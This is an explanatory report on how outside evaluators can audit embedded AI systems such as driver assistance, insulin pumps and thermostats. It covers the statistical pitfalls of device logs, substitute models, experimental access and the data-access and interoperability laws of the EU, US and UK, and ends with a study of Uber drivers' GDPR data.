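The rate is 5 per cent in low sun and 1 per cent at midday, both on bridges and on open road, so the bridge has no effect. The totals differ only because people drove over bridges and on open road at different times of day. Perhaps the bridges are on a commuter route that is busiest at sunrise, so 80 per cent of the bridge passes were in low sun, against 10 per cent of the passes on open road. The total for bridges is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%, and the total for open road is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%. Statisticians call this confounding, with sunlight as the confounder.

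If the log didn't record the light, the group would have only the bottom row. It would report a fault involving bridges, and the manufacturer's engineers would look for one and find nothing. Later comparisons could also be misleading. If the commuters changed their hours, so that only 200 of the next 1,000 bridge passes were in low sun, the rate near bridges would drop to 1.8 per cent. The group might then conclude that a software update had fixed a fault that never existed.

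In this case the group could fill in the missing information, because the sun's height can be calculated from the time and location, and weather services can supply the cloud cover. But no outside source will show whether the camera was dirty or a lorry was in the next lane.

Splitting the data works here because a bridge does not affect the sun's position, but it can mislead if the group splits by something a bridge does affect, such as shadows on the road. Many of the drivers who complained to NHTSA about Teslas described sunny roads with shadows on them. Suppose bridges did cause false braking by casting shadows. If the group split its passes by whether there was a shadow on the road, bridges would seem to have no effect, even though they were the cause. To choose what to split by, the group needs some idea of what causes what, and the log does not contain that.

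Small numbers are another reason for caution. Five brakings in 100 passes are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 per cent, so a real study with these figures could not rule out a moderate effect of bridges. Location does sometimes affect braking; Nissan reprogrammed the radar and driver-assistance components of some 2017 and 2018 Rogue models because their emergency braking could activate needlessly at certain railway crossings and metal overpasses.

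### Other obstacles in the log

A log may contain no example of the situation that matters most, because a system that works well can prevent that situation from arising. An insulin pump that keeps its wearer's glucose within a normal range will record thousands of ordinary doses and perhaps none given during a very rapid fall. A car that always brakes early for pedestrians leaves no record of what it would do with one five metres ahead. Recruiting more volunteers adds variety. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems, includes driving logs that volunteers recorded in more than 80 cities around the world. But if no volunteer has met a situation, the observed frequency of any response to it is zero divided by zero, and researchers can only assume a probability.

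Users also adapt to their devices. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) describes interviews with Tesla users, who were more likely to switch the system off after it braked harshly. One driver's car dropped from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on an interstate in perfect weather. The driver looked for a report of the event, found none, and stopped using the system for about a month. If the drivers who suffer most from false braking stop using the feature, a larger share of the logged passes comes from other drivers, and the measured rate falls even though the software is the same. Drivers also alter the events themselves. In the cases NHTSA examined, they typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, so the recorded loss of speed is smaller than it would otherwise have been.

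The software can change without the user noticing. Tesla moved from combining radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data matched that transition. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected slowing. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, but fading publicity could explain part of that decline. A study that pooled all these years would average different versions of the software and describe none of them accurately. For example, if one version brakes falsely in 3 per cent of low-sun passes and its successor in 1 per cent, a log with equal shares of both gives a rate of 2 per cent.

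The obvious remedy is to record the software version with every event, but even a regulator may lack this information. NHTSA had been investigating crashes of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in glare and poor visibility for 17 months when it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It still did not know when Tesla had deployed an update that detects when the cameras can't see well, or which cars had it. Tesla's own analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. A consumer group without version numbers could ask its volunteers to note the date of each update, or look for days on which many cars began to behave differently. The first method misses silent updates, and the second works badly if the manufacturer releases an update to a few cars at a time.

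Logs also mix human and automatic actions. Suppose a thermostat's target temperature drops to 17 degrees at ten every evening, and the log does not show whether the software or a resident lowered it. A researcher who attributed every change to the software would conclude that the thermostat had learned the household's habits perfectly, even if a resident had made every change by hand. In cars, a field that shows whether the assistance is on does not fully separate the two. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act while the system still counted as engaged.

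Responsibility is hard to divide even when the record correctly shows who was in control. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. An evaluator who assigned each second to whoever was in control would blame the drivers for most of the closest approaches, although the approach had begun under the system.

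Finally, timestamps may be too coarse, or those from different devices may not match. The median driver in Wang and Zhou's data acted 0.08 seconds before the system switched off. A log with one entry per second cannot show that order, though signals recorded up to 100 times a second can. The University of Virginia's controller sets a new insulin rate every five minutes, using readings from a separate glucose sensor. If the two clocks are five minutes apart, a log can pair each dose with the previous reading. When glucose rises from 120 to 140 milligrams per decilitre, the dose meant for 140 then appears next to 120, so the pump seems to give more insulin at a given glucose level than it does. When glucose falls, it seems to give less. A researcher could mistake this error for a response to the direction of change.

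### Fitting a substitute model

If the log is good enough, the group can try to summarise all the responses at once with a substitute model. This is a program that takes a recorded situation and predicts the action that the real system would take. Researchers choose a general form for the model, which may be a short formula or a large neural network, with adjustable numbers called parameters. They then search for the parameters that make the predictions match the recorded actions as closely as possible. For an action with a size, such as a dose, the usual measure is the average squared error:

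(1/N) × Σ (predicted action in situation i − recorded action in situation i)²

For an action that either happens or doesn't, such as emergency braking, the model is fitted to predict a high probability where the action occurred and a low one where it did not.

A model can match the records it was fitted to by memorising them, so researchers set some records aside and test the model on those. They should set aside all the records from particular drivers or cars, because two records a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and the test is too easy if one is used for fitting and the other for testing. If the software may have changed, it would also be sensible to set aside the latest months of records.

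The most impressive results come from insulin dosing. Castillo and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the University of Virginia's controller, which solves an optimisation problem for every dose and needs more computing power than a small wearable device can easily provide. Two of their networks received regulatory clearance for clinical testing. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* summarises a trial in which six adults used a network of this kind for a week. Ninety-nine per cent of its small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's. The network took up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version.

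An outsider should not expect to do as well from a patient's records. Castillo and colleagues had the original controller, so they could calculate the correct dose for any situation they chose. They did this because ordinary data had given poor results. Common situations dominate the average error, so a network trained on unfiltered data can be very accurate in those and poor in rare ones. They removed near-duplicates and kept more examples from the regions where a small change in the inputs greatly alters the dose, which made the networks four times as accurate. An outsider can also remove duplicates, but cannot find out what dose the pump would have given in a situation that never occurred.

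Car-following, how a car adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, is closer to what the consumer group could attempt. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) fits a formula with five parameters to three datasets of automated vehicles, with errors below 10 per cent for the gap and around 1 per cent for the speed. The formula fit human drivers less well, so software may be easier to imitate than people. But the errors were measured on the same trajectories used to calibrate the formula, so they don't show how well it would predict new ones.

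Wang and Zhou fitted a formula for how people brake after taking over from the system, using 822 cases, and always tested it on drivers whose data had not been used to fit it. Over five seconds, the predicted gap to the vehicle ahead was typically off by 1.34 metres when the formula was given that vehicle's actual movements, and by 1.84 metres when it had to predict those as well. A second formula, which makes different assumptions about how drivers decide to brake, was typically off by 1.35 metres when given the actual movements, so the records give little basis for choosing between the two. Wang and Zhou also warn against reading the first formula's delay of 0.34 seconds as a human reaction time, because it includes delays in the vehicle and in the signal processing.

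They also built a model that comes close to a response claim. For each quarter-second in which a car under automatic control was closing in on another, it estimates the probability that the system will disengage. Its main new input is how much faster the car is closing the gap, relative to the gap's length, than it would under the fitted human braking. Larger values went with more disengagements, but adding this input only raised the model's score from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of risky moments above safe ones, so it helped little in predicting individual disengagements.

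The ranges that models predict may also be far too narrow. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) tests models that predict a range of outcomes rather than a single one. In 109 tests on held-out drives by 11 drivers, even with the best of the fitting methods compared, the range that should have contained 90 per cent of the outcomes contained only 42.1 per cent. Widening the range cannot fully solve the problem if the formula has the wrong shape. A group that published a response probability and a narrow margin of error straight from such a model could be badly wrong even about ordinary traffic.

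### Why a good fit may not carry over

Suppose two substitute models for an insulin pump predict the same dose at every glucose level between 80 and 250, the range covered by the records. Above 250, one keeps raising the dose and the other stops at a maximum. The held-out records come from the same range as the rest, so both models have the same error on them, and the log gives no reason to prefer either. But if the patient's glucose reaches 350, they will predict very different doses. Held-out records can be used to check whether a model has memorised its examples, but not how it performs in situations that are missing from the whole log.

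The clearest experimental evidence comes from comma.ai, where Goff and colleagues trained one driving policy only on recordings of human driving and two others by letting them drive in simulators built from such recordings. On 1,500 held-out recordings, the first policy had the smallest error, at 0.361 compared with 0.369 and 0.394. But when all three steered a simulated car, it passed 5 of 24 tests of returning to a good position in the lane, while the others passed all 24. It completed 8 of 20 lane changes, while the others completed 20 and 19.

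A driving model's actions affect the situations it encounters next. In a recording, the human driver keeps the car in the lane whatever the model predicts. When the model steers, a small error moves the car slightly off its usual path, where the recordings contain fewer examples, so the next error tends to be larger. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that tests on recordings often penalise a manoeuvre that differs from the human's but is just as good, and that other road users in a recording usually don't react to the model.

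Tests on recordings have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published scores for eight driving methods on two benchmarks, one that uses recorded data and one in which the method drives in simulation. The rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, although some methods changed places. But the collision component of the recorded-data score predicted performance in simulation only weakly, with a correlation of 0.45. That is discouraging for safety research, though eight methods are too few to say much about a single component.

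A model can also learn a shortcut. In an example from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), a model is given images of the road and the dashboard, and learns to brake when the brake indicator is already lit. Its predictions are usually right, because a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later, but it has learned nothing about what makes drivers brake. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes related cases, such as models that repeat their previous action, and notes that more data does not help where copying an input reproduces the recorded action exactly.

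The consumer group could easily make this mistake. At ten records a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 records. If the car brakes falsely once, for two seconds, a model that always repeats the previous record is wrong only twice, when the braking starts and when it stops. It is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time but never predicts the start of a false braking. The group should therefore judge its model only by how well it predicts when the car starts to brake, and should remove earlier brake signals from the model's inputs.

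The group can still use a substitute model for auditing, even if the model cannot drive a car. If the group only wants to know what the real system does in situations that the log covers well, errors do not build up, because the real car supplies each new situation. Errors can build up when someone uses the model to simulate a crash that never happened, so it would be misleading to present the result as the behaviour of the manufacturer's system.

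The group would also want to check that the records it received are typical of the car. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) sets out a method for this. It uses driving data released by the robotaxi company Waymo to estimate how a car that is slowing to a stop moves from one tenth of a second to the next. It then calculates how probable the movements of Waymo cars in separate aerial video are under those estimates, allowing for measurement error in the video. The group could test a carmaker's records in a similar way by filming cars from a motorway bridge. If the filmed cars often moved in ways that were very unlikely given the records, the group would need to re-examine the records or its model of them.

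### Which claims survive with which records

In the table below, sensor data means measurements of the device's surroundings, motion or condition, without any record of what the software or the user did. Action data means a log of the system's actions, with times and places.

| Claim | Sensor data only | Action data only | Both, matched in time, with the software version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Partly: the car slowed on an empty road, but who braked is unknown | Partly: the system braked, but whether it had a reason is unknown | Yes |
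| Frequency | An upper limit at best | Yes for all automatic braking, if the distance is known; no for false braking | Yes |
| Response | No | Only for circumstances that follow from time and place | Yes, for situations that are common in the log and well described in it |
| Mechanism | No | No | No, though the records can rule out some explanations |

Sensor data alone is better evidence of what the software did in a car than in most devices, because braking shows clearly in the speed data. People seldom brake hard on an empty road, so the number of hard brakings recorded there might be only slightly higher than the number of false automatic ones. Sensor data from a thermostat is weaker evidence, since a falling room temperature may mean that the software turned down the heating or that somebody opened a window.

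Action data alone is useful for counting events. If a manufacturer supplied only a list of automatic brakings and the distance driven, the group could compare software versions or car models, as NHTSA did with the trucks but without relying on complaints. It could also work out the height of the sun at each braking. To estimate a response probability, it would also need the times and places of drives without automatic braking. Even then, it couldn't tell a false braking from one that saved a cyclist.

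With both kinds of data, the group could support three of the four claims. The response claim is the least secure of the three, because it holds only for the recorded situations and only if no important confounder is missing. In practice, the group may get the speed, brake pressure and times of intervention but no images, since many cars probably delete them. It would then know much more about when the car braked than about what was in front of it.

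Even perfect records of ordinary driving cannot establish the mechanism claim, because many things change at once. For example, the sun is low when the traffic is heavy, and the traffic is heavy near the bridges. To separate such causes, the group would have to put the same car in the same place and change one thing at a time.

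## Reading records and testing the device: interoperability and access rights in other laws

To change one thing at a time, the consumer group must control what the device senses or tell it what to do, and then observe the result. A right to records doesn't allow this. The group needs functional access, which is the ability to send commands or inputs to a device. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction for AI audits in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. Black-box access lets an auditor query a system and observe its outputs, and white-box access also lets the auditor examine its inner workings. They consider black-box access insufficient for outside auditors. Someone with only a device's log has even less access, because they can't choose any of the inputs, which all came from the weather and the household.

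### What an experiment adds

Suppose a learning thermostat starts the heating an hour early on some winter mornings. Its owner wants to know whether the software is responding to the room temperature it measures overnight or to the frost forecast it downloads. She has a log of 100 nights, and frost was forecast for 50 of them. The room fell to 16 degrees on 45 of those nights and on 5 of the other 50, and stayed at 19 degrees on the rest.

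Suppose also, though she cannot know this, that the software ignores the room temperature. It starts early on 90 per cent of nights with a frost forecast and 10 per cent of nights without one. Her log will then show the following rates of early starts:

- Room at 16 degrees: (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 50 = 82%
- Room at 19 degrees: (5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1) / 50 = 18%

The room temperature seems to matter a great deal because of the same confounding that misled the consumer group about bridges. If the log included the forecast, she could group the nights by forecast, though only ten nights would break the usual pattern. She couldn't do this if the forecast went straight from a server to the software and left no record.

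Now suppose she can send the thermostat temperature readings of her choice. Each night she tosses a coin and sends 16 degrees for heads and 19 for tails. The coin has no connection with the weather, so about half the nights in each group will have a frost forecast, and the heating will start early on about 50 per cent of nights in both. Statisticians write the difference like this:

P(early start | reading = 16) = 0.82, but P(early start | do(reading = 16)) = 0.50

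The "do" means that someone set the reading instead of observing it. With 50 nights in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points, so she can rule out a large effect of the room temperature, though not a small one. She didn't need to know that the forecast mattered, or even that the thermostat used one. She can also send readings that her home never produces, such as 2 degrees, to study situations missing from any log.

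The experiment could change the device while she measures it, because a thermostat that learns may learn from the false readings. The experiment would also run the heating in a house where people live. She would do better to test a spare unit and reset it regularly.

To test the decision she wanted to study, she also has to supply inputs rather than commands. If she orders the thermostat to heat to 20 degrees, she bypasses that decision and tests only the boiler. The laws discussed below mostly concern commands, but this matters less because owners can often supply inputs without needing a legal right. She could warm the sensor with a lamp, and testers on a track can put a foam car in front of a real one. She can't supply the forecast this way, because it comes from the manufacturer's server.

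### "Interoperability" in the Data Act

The Data Act's chapter on interoperability does not let people operate each other's devices. Article 2(40) defines interoperability as the ability of networks, connected products, services and other components "to exchange and use data in order to perform their functions". Although the definition includes connected products, the duties in Articles 33 to 36 fall on businesses other than the makers of these products.

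Article 33 is about data spaces, in which organisations share data under common rules. Participants who offer data must describe their datasets, formats and means of access. Articles 34 and 35 are meant to let customers use several cloud services at once or switch between them. Article 35 mentions "behavioural interoperability", but this refers to cloud services. Article 36 sets requirements for smart contracts, programs that carry out a data sharing agreement automatically.

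None of these provisions lets a user send a command to a device. The lawmakers knew about commands, since recital 17 describes related services as ones that may transmit commands affecting a product's "action or behaviour". An evaluator may be able to obtain records of such commands, but the Act does not oblige a manufacturer to accept commands from anyone who could not already send them. The Commission's guidance on vehicle data also does not address access to vehicle functions.

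Common formats would still make records easier to read. If a data space for cars adopted one format for braking events, the consumer group could compare ten makes without writing a converter for each. The Commission can ask standards bodies to draft standards for data spaces, and can adopt its own specifications if those bodies fail to deliver.

### Phones and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act comes closer to functional access, but only for the operating systems of gatekeepers such as Apple and Google. Article 6(7) requires them to let other providers' services and hardware interoperate, effectively and free of charge, with the features their operating systems control, on the same terms as their own products. A university that offers no service may not qualify, so an evaluator would probably have to publish an app first.

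The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) sets out nine iPhone features that Apple must open to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. They include notifications, pairing, fast Wi-Fi transfers and the ability of a device's app to keep running in the background. Apple's gatekeeper status seems fairly secure. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the EU's General Court upheld the designation for iOS and the App Store in July 2026, though Apple could still appeal on points of law.

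Because the decision opens the iPhone to other companies' devices, it could help evaluators make their own recordings, though it doesn't help anyone send commands to an Apple Watch or a thermostat. The consumer group might give volunteers a small wireless thermometer to put beside their thermostats, with an app that logs the temperature all night. The group could then check the manufacturer's file against measurements the manufacturer never handled. It could also request an iPhone feature that Apple had not yet opened. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) describes a second decision, which requires Apple to give developers better technical documentation and a more predictable timetable for such requests.

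A decision of 16 July 2026 on Google's Android goes much further. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must open 11 features to competing AI services, most of them by 1 August 2027. One is access to the AI models that run on the phone, such as Gemini Nano. Outside developers could already use these models, but Google must now guarantee them the same access its own services get, including the same performance. An evaluator could write an app that has the model summarise the same thousand paragraphs before and after an update, and compare the results. This is functional access in the full sense, because the evaluator chooses the inputs to an embedded AI system.

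Another feature, screen automation, lets an AI service operate other apps on the user's behalf. An AI assistant built for research could open a thermostat's app every evening and set a target temperature that the researchers chose at random. It could do this even though the thermostat's manufacturer has no duties under the Digital Markets Act, but the manufacturer's terms of use might forbid it.

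Screen automation is one of five features that Google may restrict to services certified as meeting privacy, security and integrity standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Google, or a certifier it approves, decides whether its competitors qualify. Some of the conditions are also vague, such as the requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In the Apple decision, however, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who benefits. The article suggests that the Commission probably sees AI agents as riskier than headphones, which seems reasonable. But an evaluator examining Google's own AI would need permission from Google or its approved certifier, and Google could later suspend the certificate.

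*Keeping the Gate* also calls it regrettable that the final decision mentions APIs, the documented interfaces through which programs call each other, less often than the draft did. Outsiders can call an API and compare its behavior with its documentation. If Google can provide a function by other means, that function may be harder for them to check. According to Digital Policy Alert, Google asked the General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision, so it may not stand in its present form.

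### Cars and the right to repair them

Independent garages have had a form of functional access to cars for years. Under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's law on approving vehicles for sale, manufacturers must give independent operators unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory access to diagnostic and repair information. A garage needs to send data as well as read it. For example, Belron, which owns the windscreen repairer Carglass, points out that a garage may have to recalibrate the driver-assistance system after replacing a windscreen, and that this requires access to the car's data stream.

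Fiat Chrysler's Italian company put a "secure gateway" in front of that data stream. Garages had to register, connect their diagnostic tool to the company's server and pay for a subscription. Carglass and the German repair chain ATU sued, and on 5 October 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in their favour. Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice facilitates access to vehicle data* (2023) explains that, under the ruling, manufacturers must grant both read and write access through the diagnostic port and cannot add conditions beyond those in the regulation.

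The case then returned to the regional court in Cologne. The company, by now part of Stellantis, argued that the Court of Justice had overlooked the company's cybersecurity duties. The Cologne court rejected this argument and upheld the claim in full, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024). Osborne Clarke, which represented the claimants, expected the judgment to affect six pending cases against other manufacturers.

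A second ruling of the Court of Justice, against the truck maker Scania, is more useful for reading records. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that manufacturers must supply repair information in a form that computers can process, so static PDF pages are not enough. *Car manufacturers must make vehicle identification numbers available to independent operators* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) explains that they must also provide these numbers, and that doing so is compatible with the GDPR even where a number identifies the vehicle's owner.

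The law has changed since these judgments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) acknowledges that the old rules did not take enough account of cybersecurity, and it now permits some security conditions. Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways* explains that a manufacturer may require the diagnostic tool and its maker to identify themselves. If a garage wants to change something in the car, the manufacturer may also require identification from the garage and sometimes from the individual mechanic. These rules have applied since 23 June 2026, so older summaries of the 2023 ruling, which suggested that almost any gateway was unlawful, are out of date.

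The new regulation widens access in other respects. Manufacturers must enable two-way access to the data stream through the diagnostic port and any other connection their own dealers use, including remote ones. They must also provide the information needed to calibrate and repair driver-assistance systems, a list of each car's factory-fitted options, and the information needed to identify the correct software update for each component. This information would help the consumer group find out what equipment and software each car has.

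Whether the group may use these rights depends on who it is and what it is doing. The regulation's definition of an independent operator includes automobile clubs and businesses that offer inspection and testing, as well as garages, so a motoring organisation would be a better applicant than a university. The purpose must also be repair and maintenance. AFCAR, an alliance of aftermarket businesses, emphasised this limit after the 2023 ruling and called for a new law on access to vehicle data, functions and resources. A club investigating a member's complaint about false braking should qualify because it is diagnosing a fault, but a study of a thousand cars with no reported fault probably would not. Manufacturers can also limit how recipients use some of the driver-assistance information.

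Even a fully qualified garage can't do with a car what the thermostat's owner did with her temperature readings. A diagnostic tool may be able to engage the brakes, but that tests the brakes, not the software's decision to use them. The rules don't require manufacturers to let anyone feed invented camera images into the software. The manufacturer may also make the data stream read-only while the car is moving, as long as it applies the same restriction to its own dealers.

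The group can avoid much of this by using a test track. It can lay a dark strip across the road to imitate a shadow, drive over the spot 200 times with the strip present or absent at random, and read the car's signals live through the port. The strip supplies the input, so the group needs only read access. This method would work well for a fault that occurs in one in twenty passes. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 kilometres, the group would first have to learn from the records of many cars which conditions to imitate.

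### American and British laws

The laws outside the EU that are most often compared with the Data Act have different purposes, and an evaluator would get quite different things from them.

| Law | Records an evaluator could obtain | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts vehicle telematics law (2020) | Data related to diagnosis, repair or maintenance, through the owner or a repairer the owner authorises | Yes, if needed for maintenance, diagnosis or repair |
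| US federal REPAIR Act (a bill, reintroduced in 2025) | Data for diagnosis, repair and calibration, through the owner or someone the owner chooses | Mainly through repair tools |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | None until ministers make regulations for a sector | Possibly, if the regulations let an authorised person act for the customer |

The Massachusetts law, which voters approved in a 2020 referendum, is the most ambitious of the three. It requires manufacturers whose cars transmit data wirelessly to provide an open, standardised platform, starting with model year 2022, and owners are supposed to reach their data through a mobile app. The carmakers' trade association sued the state soon after the vote. A federal judge ruled against the association in February 2025, and it appealed. An evaluator in Massachusetts would have the same difficulty as one in Europe, since the law gives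 repairers access to the data only for repair and maintenance. But owners have direct access to their data and could presumably pass it to the evaluator.

The REPAIR Act would extend similar rights nationwide. Like the Massachusetts law, it covers only vehicles, so it would not help researchers study thermostats or insulin pumps.

The British Act could cover any kind of device, but by itself it gives nobody a right to device data. It allows ministers to create "smart data" schemes, modelled on open banking, in which businesses must share a customer's data with the customer or someone the customer authorises. A scheme can also let the authorised person take actions the customer could take. If ministers created one for home energy, a research group might be able to change a volunteer's heating settings as well as read them. But ministers could also limit the scheme to tariffs and bills.

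### When security is a good reason to refuse

Manufacturers often oppose functional access on safety or cybersecurity grounds, and the Data Act itself has security restrictions. These objections are sometimes right. In June 2023, NHTSA advised carmakers not to comply with the Massachusetts law because an attacker might use open remote access to control the steering, acceleration or brakes of many cars at once. Two months later, it accepted that a short-range connection such as Bluetooth could be a safe way to comply. An attacker would have to be near each car, which makes an attack on a whole fleet impractical.

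The objection is therefore strongest when a command can physically harm someone, the channel works at a distance, and one stolen password gives access to many devices. It is much weaker for a cable plugged into a parked car, and weaker still if the cable can only read data. A read-only connection can still leak personal data or help a hacker look for flaws, but it cannot send commands such as applying the brakes. A paid subscription, like the one Fiat Chrysler required, does not improve security.

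An insulin pump is a harder case, because nobody should be able to send false glucose readings to a pump that a patient is wearing. If the manufacturer builds an input channel into every pump so that researchers can test one on a bench, the channel also exists in the pumps patients wear, and a flaw in its protection could kill someone. Supplying researchers with separate test units that run the same software and have the channel enabled would be safer, but none of the laws described here requires a manufacturer to do this.

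It also matters who decides when security justifies restricting access. The new EU vehicle rules let a manufacturer temporarily suspend a garage's access after a cybersecurity incident or serious abuse, but under the control of the authority that approves vehicles. They also require manufacturers to keep security conditions necessary and proportionate. According to *Keeping the Gate*, the Commission held in the Apple decision that a gatekeeper cannot justify a restriction merely by arguing that outsiders can't be trusted. Evaluators need this protection more than garages do, because a company has an obvious motive to treat its critics as a security risk.

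### A right that belongs to researchers

All the rights so far depend on owning a device, repairing one or competing with its maker. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives rights to researchers directly. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by the authorities can obtain non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data, and the platforms assess those requests themselves.

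*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, accepted only 4.7 per cent of the requests it received. It refused a request from Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit that wanted to look for foreign interference and coordinated fake accounts around the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case against X because it waited too long to ask for an urgent order. This time it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. The regional court in Berlin ruled that it had no jurisdiction, but on 17 February 2026 the city's higher regional court overturned that decision and ordered X to provide access through its API until 30 June, without a limit on volume.

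The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce in court themselves, without waiting for the Commission to act. It also rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that the group's political aims disqualified it. And it allowed the group to sue in Germany instead of Ireland, where X has its European base and litigation is expensive. The three writers work for Democracy Reporting International and the organisation that supported its lawsuit, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. *Data access under the DSA*, by Hausfeld, the law firm on the same side, describes the judgment as final. But other German courts do not have to follow it, and the court did not decide what counts as publicly available data or what researchers can do if the data they receive is inaccurate.

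With a similar right for connected products, the consumer group could ask a carmaker for records of every automatic braking in its fleet, without recruiting 500 owners or worrying about whether the volunteers were representative. It would still need its test track to find out what caused the braking, because it would receive only records. However, Article 40 does not cover carmakers, and Hartmann and colleagues found that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no access to data. They call for amendments that would open both data and models to outside auditors, at least for high-risk systems.

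## What outsiders have learned from data obtained by users

Because carmakers have no duty to open their records to researchers, the consumer group depends on what users can obtain for it. Nobody appears to have published a study that used a Data Act request to examine an embedded AI system, although the right has applied since September 2025. In the nearest example, the field test by the data marketplace Caruso, the company examined how much data different carmakers supply, not how their software behaves. Legal scholars such as Fenwick and colleagues describe the new rights but have not tested them. The right has applied for only fifteen months, which is not long to recruit volunteers, argue with manufacturers and publish, so it is too early to conclude that it is useless.

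The evidence so far comes from people who got their data by other means. Uber drivers used the GDPR, people with diabetes copied records from their own devices, and the lawyers in a case about a fatal Tesla crash recovered a file from the car's computer.

### Uber's pay, reconstructed from drivers' files

Uber's system for setting fares and pay runs on the company's servers, not on a connected device, and the drivers had to rely on privacy law to get its records. But they were in much the same position as the owner of a car that brakes for no reason, because each driver saw only his own trips and only the company could compare everyone's.

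In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK, beginning in London. Before that, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, most recently 25 per cent. Now the fare and the driver's pay vary independently, according to the place, the time, how likely someone is to cancel, and factors that Uber has not disclosed. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid. One driver asked a passenger and learned that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32, but Uber has since banned drivers from asking.

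In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used GDPR access requests to find out what had changed. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Drivers signed an affidavit authorising the organisation to request and receive their data, and 258 of them volunteered theirs for the study. The responses arrived between October 2023 and December 2024 and covered more than 1.5 million trips since 2016.

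Each response typically contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. To work out what the columns meant, the researchers used Uber's own guide, compared the files with drivers' weekly earnings reports, and checked their interpretation with drivers and organisers. A tool on a dedicated laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office cleaned the files. For the main analysis, the researchers received a version that had no names or email addresses and used coded driver numbers. They also held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure. Those drivers cared a great deal about time spent waiting for a job, which Uber does not count as working time.

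If waiting counts as work, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. On Uber's definition, which excludes waiting, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from longer waits. These figures are all before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

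Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as Uber had maintained, but the median rose to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it made a loss. Its share tended to be higher on expensive trips, which lets it collect more money without raising the average percentage. For example, if Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25, but Uber has kept £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34 per cent.

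Binns and colleagues estimate that, before its other costs, Uber kept £8.47 for each hour a driver spent on trips from 2020 to early 2022 and £11.70 in 2023 and 2024, a rise of 38 per cent. They adjusted hourly pay for inflation but do not mention doing the same for these figures. Prices rose steeply in those years, so the real increase may have been much smaller.

An Uber spokesperson rejected the study, saying "We do not recognise the figures in this report" (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). The spokesperson added that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that every driver receives a weekly summary of how Uber and the driver split the money. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer, so the increase does not contradict the study. Hourly figures for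 all of Uber's drivers would be a much better answer, but the statement contained none.

### What the Uber files could not show

The files recorded what Uber charged and paid, but not how it calculated either amount. Binns and colleagues could not determine how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period. Their sample was small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to join. The sample had a similar mix of men and women to the wider workforce and was only slightly younger, but this does not show whether the volunteers had fared worse than other drivers.

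The files Uber supplied did not include a number identifying each trip, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their timestamps. This worked for drivers' pay, but not for costs such as London's congestion charge.

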